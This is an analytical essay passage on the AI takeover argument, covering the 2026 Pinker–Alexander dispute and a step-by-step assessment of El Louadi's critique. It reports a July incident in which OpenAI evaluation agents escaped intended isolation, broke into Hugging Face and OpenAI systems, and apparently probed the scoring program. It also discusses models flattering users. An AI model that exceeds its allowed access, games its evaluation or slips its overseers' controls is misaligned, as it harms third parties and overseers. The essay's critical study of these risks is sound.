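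Like Russell Johnson, Fisher and Severini think that belief in AGI can help bring it about. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, makes the related complaint that in scenarios where people gradually lose control to AI, feedback only ever makes things worse, as if nobody would notice the danger and resist. The reaction to Coxon's resignation suggests that some people would do both.

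### Tests that a true warning can pass

Any warning of an unprecedented event would fail some of these tests. Such an event has no reference class, and nobody has a record of predicting things like it. Earlier predictions of catastrophe will nearly always have failed, and the first people to give the warning will often be few and strange. Each of these facts is a reason to start with a low estimate, but they apply equally to true and false warnings.

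Physicists who warned in 1939 that an atomic bomb was possible would have failed on most of these counts. No bomb had ever existed, and sensible people could have taken the idea for science fiction. But others could check the physicists' theory in a laboratory. A chain reaction was possible only if a uranium nucleus released spare neutrons when it split, and several teams measured those neutrons that spring, six years before the first explosion.

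Giving a date is a weaker test than it seems, because apocalyptic preachers do it too. The American preacher William Miller and his followers expected Christ to return on 22 October 1844. When he did not, some decided that the date was right but the event had taken place in heaven. A better test is whether people lower their confidence after a failed prediction or reinterpret it. Armstrong and Sotala accepted Grace's correction, and Yudkowsky gave up the plan behind his date. On the other side, Seth Lazar became more worried when AI systems did things he had doubted they could do.

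Risk analysis is also easier to tell from apocalyptic belief when a forecaster separates the steps of an argument and says how confident she is in each, as Carlsmith does. MIRI's claim that extinction is the expected outcome does worse on this test, because it requires a high probability at every step. The claim that the fear is only a myth also does worse, unless its defenders say which premise is false and why.

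The neutron measurement suggests the most useful test, which Cegłowski thought impossible. Nobody can safely experiment on a superintelligence, but the takeover argument includes claims about how training shapes goals and whether capable systems resist shutdown. Researchers can study both in existing systems.

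## 2018 to 2026: Pinker, Alexander and the evidence from AI agents

Steven Pinker, a Harvard psychologist who writes about language and human progress, published his case against the takeover argument in 2018, when no AI system was capable enough to test it on. In the autumn of 2026 he argued about it publicly with Scott Alexander, a blogger who had by then helped write *AI 2027*. AI had changed greatly in between, so their dispute gives some idea of whether evidence changes the views of either side.

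### Pinker's case in *Enlightenment Now*

In *Enlightenment Now* (2018), Pinker argues that people who fear a takeover confuse intelligence with motivation. He defines intelligence as the ability to find new means to a goal, and the goal has to come from somewhere else. Humans are clever and also like to dominate because they are products of natural selection, which is a competitive process. An engineer who designs a clever machine does not need to add the wish to dominate. Pinker thinks they also treat intelligence as an elixir that solves any problem. He argues that a mind cannot work out what the world is like just by thinking faster, because it has to propose explanations and test them, and experiments take time.

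Pinker thought some of the best-known scenarios were self-refuting. For a machine to turn people into paperclips, it would have to be intelligent enough to overpower everyone yet fail to understand that nobody meant it to do this, and the people capable of designing it would have to be foolish enough to give it control of the world without testing it. He also worried that talk of doom makes people give up. He cited a 2013 survey in four English-speaking countries, in which most of the respondents who expected our way of life to end within a century agreed that, with such a grim future, people have to focus on looking after themselves and those they love.

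Pinker and Bostrom agree on more of this than either side usually admits. Pinker's separation of intelligence from goals is the orthogonality thesis in plainer words. Bostrom claimed that power helps with almost any goal, not that a machine would inherit the human love of power, so Pinker's account of where human ambition comes from does not address his claim. The paperclip machine could also know exactly what its designers meant and still not do it, because knowing what somebody wants is different from wanting it too. Pinker's remark about the designers is harder to answer, because it is in effect a prediction about how engineers behave, and by 2026 there was evidence about that.

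Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023) quotes a harsher version, in which Pinker complains of a community that moved from preventing malaria to "seeding the galaxy with supercomputers". He says its members start from a couple of assumptions and keep adding dubious ones. Carlsmith had already assigned a probability to each step in such an argument, so critics could say which step they doubted and by how much, but Pinker does neither in this remark.

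### A challenge to debate

On 20 September 2026 Alexander challenged Pinker on X to a public debate. He accused Pinker of saying, or helping others to say, that people fear AI because they are male, paranoid or live unconventional lives. Pinker (2026) declined six days later in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*. He wrote that formal debates reward put-downs and reduce a complicated question to two sides. He apologised for any offence, denied calling Alexander names, and praised his integrity. But he stood by his view that most doom scenarios are "preposterous", beginning with the paperclip machine.

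Alexander answered with an open letter of his own. He agreed that debates are a poor way to find the truth and said, half joking, that he had proposed one only because California does not allow duels. He thought Pinker's public writing on AI had been dishonourable.

His complaint about personal attacks applies to others besides Pinker. In *Will AI Kill You?*, Singal describes a "weirdo argument" that had become common that autumn, and cites a *New York Times* column by the computer scientist Cal Newport as an example. Newport contrasted the rationalists' excitement with the calm of Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia. But Huang sells the chips that AI companies train on, so he is no more independent than the rationalists. Singal, a journalist who gives money to effective altruist causes, admits that he may be biased too.

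### Does intelligence come in amounts?

Pinker's letter lists four arguments. In the first, he objects to treating intelligence as a quantity that one can extrapolate from animals to dull humans, clever humans and finally an all-knowing machine. He says that any intelligent system is a mechanism that is good at some problems and bad at others, and that it can learn about the world only by observation and experiment.

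Alexander replies that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in any ordinary sense of the word, and that his argument requires no deeper sense. He also reviews Pinker's record. In 2022 the psychologist Gary Marcus noticed that early language models could not say how many trophies were on a table after somebody added one. Pinker doubted Alexander's prediction that larger models would get such questions right, but GPT-4 did. In 2023 Pinker pointed to another elementary mistake and doubted that AI would improve exponentially.

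Alexander then offers evidence that intelligence is something like a single quantity. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and psychologists have found a similar pattern in rats and primates. For AI he cites Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, who found that one factor explains about 80% of the variation in models' test scores. This last result is weaker than it looks, because developers make each generation of models bigger and train it on more data, so scores on unrelated tests would rise together even if intelligence were not a single quantity. Similarly, taller children know more words only because height and vocabulary both increase with age.

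Notes from the Circus' *Intelligence Is Not a Quantity* argues for Pinker's side. The researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter collected about seventy expert definitions of intelligence, and hardly any two agreed. The essay also objects to a popular forecast that ranks successive models as a preschooler, a schoolchild and a clever teenager, and then extrapolates. Extrapolating makes sense only if the steps are equal, which nobody has shown.

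That is a good objection to forecasts that read a date off a graph. The takeover argument can do without the graph. Write $M_i$ for a machine's skill at task $i$ and $H_i$ for the best human's skill. A superintelligence is a machine for which

$$M_i > H_i \quad \text{for nearly every } i,$$

and anyone can make these comparisons one task at a time, with no common scale for adding them up. Alexander makes the same point with a joke paper from 2017, which Ben Garfinkel wrote with several people from FHI. It "proves" that no machine could ever be larger than a person, since some things are tall and others wide. A cruise ship is still larger than a person.

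Alexander concedes that progress will level off eventually, and that today's systems are better than people at some things and worse at others. He expects them to catch up on the rest, because he sees no reason for progress to stop just short of the human level. But each skill could have its own ceiling, and the lack of an argument for a low ceiling doesn't show that the ceiling is high. Pinker's remark about experiments suggests where ceilings might be low. A program that writes software can run it and see the result at once, whereas one that designs a drug has to wait for results from patients. So machines might pass people much later in medicine than in mathematics. This could give people more time, but it is no reason to think that machines would never pass them.

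### Taking control without wanting it

In his letter, Pinker repeats his older complaint that doom scenarios confuse intelligence with the desire to dominate. The complaint can be tested against an incident two months earlier, in July, when OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face. The agents were taking part in an evaluation of hacking skill, and they found a way to communicate although OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated from one another. According to Singal, they also hacked OpenAI's own infrastructure, and OpenAI noticed nothing until Hugging Face told it.

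OpenAI and METR both published reports on the break-in in August. METR found that about 1,200 agents had been exchanging messages and that about 700 joined the attack. It concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the evaluation's scoring program worked.

The agents' behaviour does not look like a lust for power, so Pinker was right that a capable machine need not have one. But he had offered its absence as a reason not to expect trouble, and the agents still took control of other people's computers because it helped with their task. This is Bostrom's instrumental convergence on a small scale. Singal also reports that one agent invited another to act if it would accept permanent death. This fits Bostrom's thesis fairly well, because he treats survival as a means that an agent should give up whenever its goal does better without it. It also fits a more ordinary explanation,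 that a program trained on human stories had picked up their language of heroic sacrifice.

The break-in shows that such behaviour can happen, but it is weak evidence of how often it does. A hacking evaluation rewards agents for gaining unauthorised access. Singal adds that OpenAI tightly limited what METR could investigate.

Hanania (2026), in *What if We're Already "Solving" Alignment?*, compares incidents like this to crash tests on cars without seat belts, airbags or automatic brakes, which don't show that the cars on sale are death traps. The comparison is fair for products, but this incident reached Hugging Face, which was not part of the test, so the testing setup was also flawed.

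Hanania also argues that new technologies usually reveal their dangers early, as cars and aeroplanes did. This is a real problem for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, whose argument depends on serious faults staying hidden until the machine is too strong to correct. The July fault came to light within days, and in the autumn OpenAI announced that it would not release its latest model because of safety concerns. Yudkowsky and Soares could answer that the July fault came to light because the victim complained, and that more capable agents might leave nothing to complain about. Hanania is not entirely independent of Pinker, since he says in *Pinker on Alignment and Intelligence* that conversations with Pinker and the economist Robin Hanson had shifted his views quite a bit.

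### AI safety and AI doom

According to a summary on the Chinese technology site IThome, Pinker admits in his letter that he underestimated how capable language models would become, and that he did not expect AI companies to release products so recklessly. The second admission weakens his 2018 argument more, because he had thought it absurd that people clever enough to build a powerful AI would give it control before testing it properly. If companies are reckless, he can no longer dismiss that part of the story as absurd.

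He accepts that bioterrorism, cyberattacks and AI agents with too few constraints are serious dangers. To address them, he recommends careful safety engineering, backed by independent oversight, accountability and human control. He distinguishes this AI safety work from AI doom, the expectation that AI will exterminate humanity, and he thinks that dwelling on doom does nothing to reduce the real dangers.

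The July agents fit both sides of this division. They belong on Pinker's list because they ran without enough constraint, but they also behaved as proponents of the takeover argument predict. An engineer who learned to prevent such break-ins would be working against both dangers. Pinker and Alexander disagree more about how severe failures could become than about which failures are possible.

Their policies are similarly close. Alexander wants better safety research and an international agreement to slow AI down. Robbins (2026), who had read both men's long pieces, finds in her satire *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl* that they agree AI is dangerous and needs regulation but not a ban. They still differ in her account, because Alexander favours limits on computing power, and a permanent ban on minds smarter than ours if alignment research fails.

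Pinker published his long answer, *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, on 23 November 2026. He begins with the worse of the two endings of *AI 2027*, in which a superintelligence behaves well until people believe they have solved alignment. It cures most diseases, ends poverty, covers the land with its own factories and then kills nearly everybody in 2030. Robbins reports one of Pinker's replies, that AI depends on people for chips and electricity, and that this dependence works as insurance. She also reports Alexander's answer that people will hand over the supply. *AI 2027* makes the same assumption, since its superintelligence does not attack until it has factories. The protection Pinker describes is therefore real but could end, and whether it does depends on what companies and governments let machines run, not on how intelligence is defined.

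He also objects to estimates of the risk. Alexander has put the chance of extinction by AI at between one in five and one in three, and Robbins quotes Pinker's description of such figures as "moods with decimal points". Narayanan and Kapoor made the same complaint at greater length. It has the same weakness here, since calling the risk "preposterous" is also an estimate of how likely it is.

Alexander's estimate of the chance of doom fell from 33% in a 2023 essay to 20% in June 2026, after three years of rapid progress in AI. Someone who took every advance as proof of doom would have raised it. Robbins puts his figure at 25 to 30% by November. If she is right, it rose again after the July break-in, though she doesn't say why.

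Pinker has changed his views on what AI can do and how companies behave, but hardly at all on what a capable machine would do with its abilities. Four days after Pinker's long answer, Shermer (2026), in *AI Doomsday Predictions Don't Add Up*, introduced an interview with him by asking whether greater intelligence comes with a desire for power, a question Pinker had answered in 2018. After July, Pinker's critics were instead asking how often an agent will seize something simply because it is useful.

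### The five steps at the end of 2026

A year before this exchange ended, Mohamed El Louadi of the University of Tunis checked the takeover argument against the evidence then available. In *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025), he found no sustained self-improvement, strategic awareness or lethal misalignment, all of which the argument requires, in the sixty years since Good wrote. He concluded that the fear was mainly an ideology that drew attention away from surveillance and the power of a few companies, but parts of his assessment were out of date within months.

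He called the models of 2025 "narrow" when discussing the first step, that machines can surpass people. That word no longer fits systems that write software, do advanced mathematics and organise a break-in. No system was better than people at everything by late 2026, so the step was still a forecast, but a much less daring one than when Good made it.

El Louadi's argument is strongest on the second step, the feedback loop, but his graphs do not strengthen it. One shows AI improving smoothly, with no sudden acceleration. However, he calculated that improvement from the growth in computing power, using a known scaling law, instead of plotting observed results. The formula is smooth, so the line would be smooth whatever had happened in the world. Another graph sets rising expenditure against shrinking yearly gains on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects. The gains fell from 16.1 points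 in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025. But scores cannot exceed 100%, so a smaller gain in points can be just as large an improvement. A program that goes from 44% to 60.1% removes 29% of its errors, and one that goes from 88% to 91.6% removes 30%. He also relies on a review by "McKenzie et al." that is missing from his reference list.

His conclusion survives these faults. Suppose that one unit of progress made by people improves AI tools enough to yield $r$ further units, which then yield $r^2$, and so on. As long as $r$ is below 1, the total is

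$$1 + r + r^2 + \dots = \frac{1}{1-r}.$$

With $r$ at 0.3, the feedback adds about 43% to what people achieve and then dies away. The process keeps itself going only if $r$ reaches 1, and then only until it runs short of chips, data or time for experiments. There is good evidence that $r$ is above zero. In 2025 Google DeepMind said that AlphaEvolve, which runs on its Gemini models, had found a way to cut Gemini's training time by 1%. Singal notes that a growing share of programmers now supervise agents that do the programming. By late 2026 nobody had shown that $r$ was close to 1. Even Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, who warned that "superintelligence is arriving", spoke of self-improvement as something that forthcoming models could do, according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*. El Louadi concedes that a lack of acceleration up to 2025 does not rule it out later.

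Pinker accepts the third step, that intelligence does not bring human values with it. El Louadi argues that this is no cause for worry because language models flatter their users, even when the users are wrong, which he takes as a sign that models defer to people too much to be dangerous. But the companies wanted truthful assistants, and their training produced programs that seek approval, which is a mild case of misalignment. The flattery also hides the problem from users, the people most likely to object.

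The July break-in weakened his verdict on the fourth step most. He had found no sign of autonomous strategy, and eight months later hundreds of agents co-operated in an attack that nobody had asked for. He had also written, without giving a source, that the rate of catastrophic failures was falling by orders of magnitude every year. Anyone who repeats that claim now needs to say what was measured and whether the count includes the July break-in.

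The last step requires a machine that could overpower humanity, and nobody has observed one. El Louadi thinks that sixty years without one should make people more sceptical. Most of those years are not evidence either way, because computers that could not write programs could not have redesigned themselves even if Good was right. The few years since language models learned to write code are some evidence against a very sudden intelligence explosion. They are almost no evidence about what a superintelligence would do, because neither side expected one to harm people before it existed.

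El Louadi's complaint about corporate power still holds. He says that four firms control 90% of the computing power behind AI, which would be a problem even if every step of the takeover argument were false. This concentration also makes the takeover argument harder to check. For example, when OpenAI's agents broke into another company, OpenAI decided how much of the evidence METR could see.
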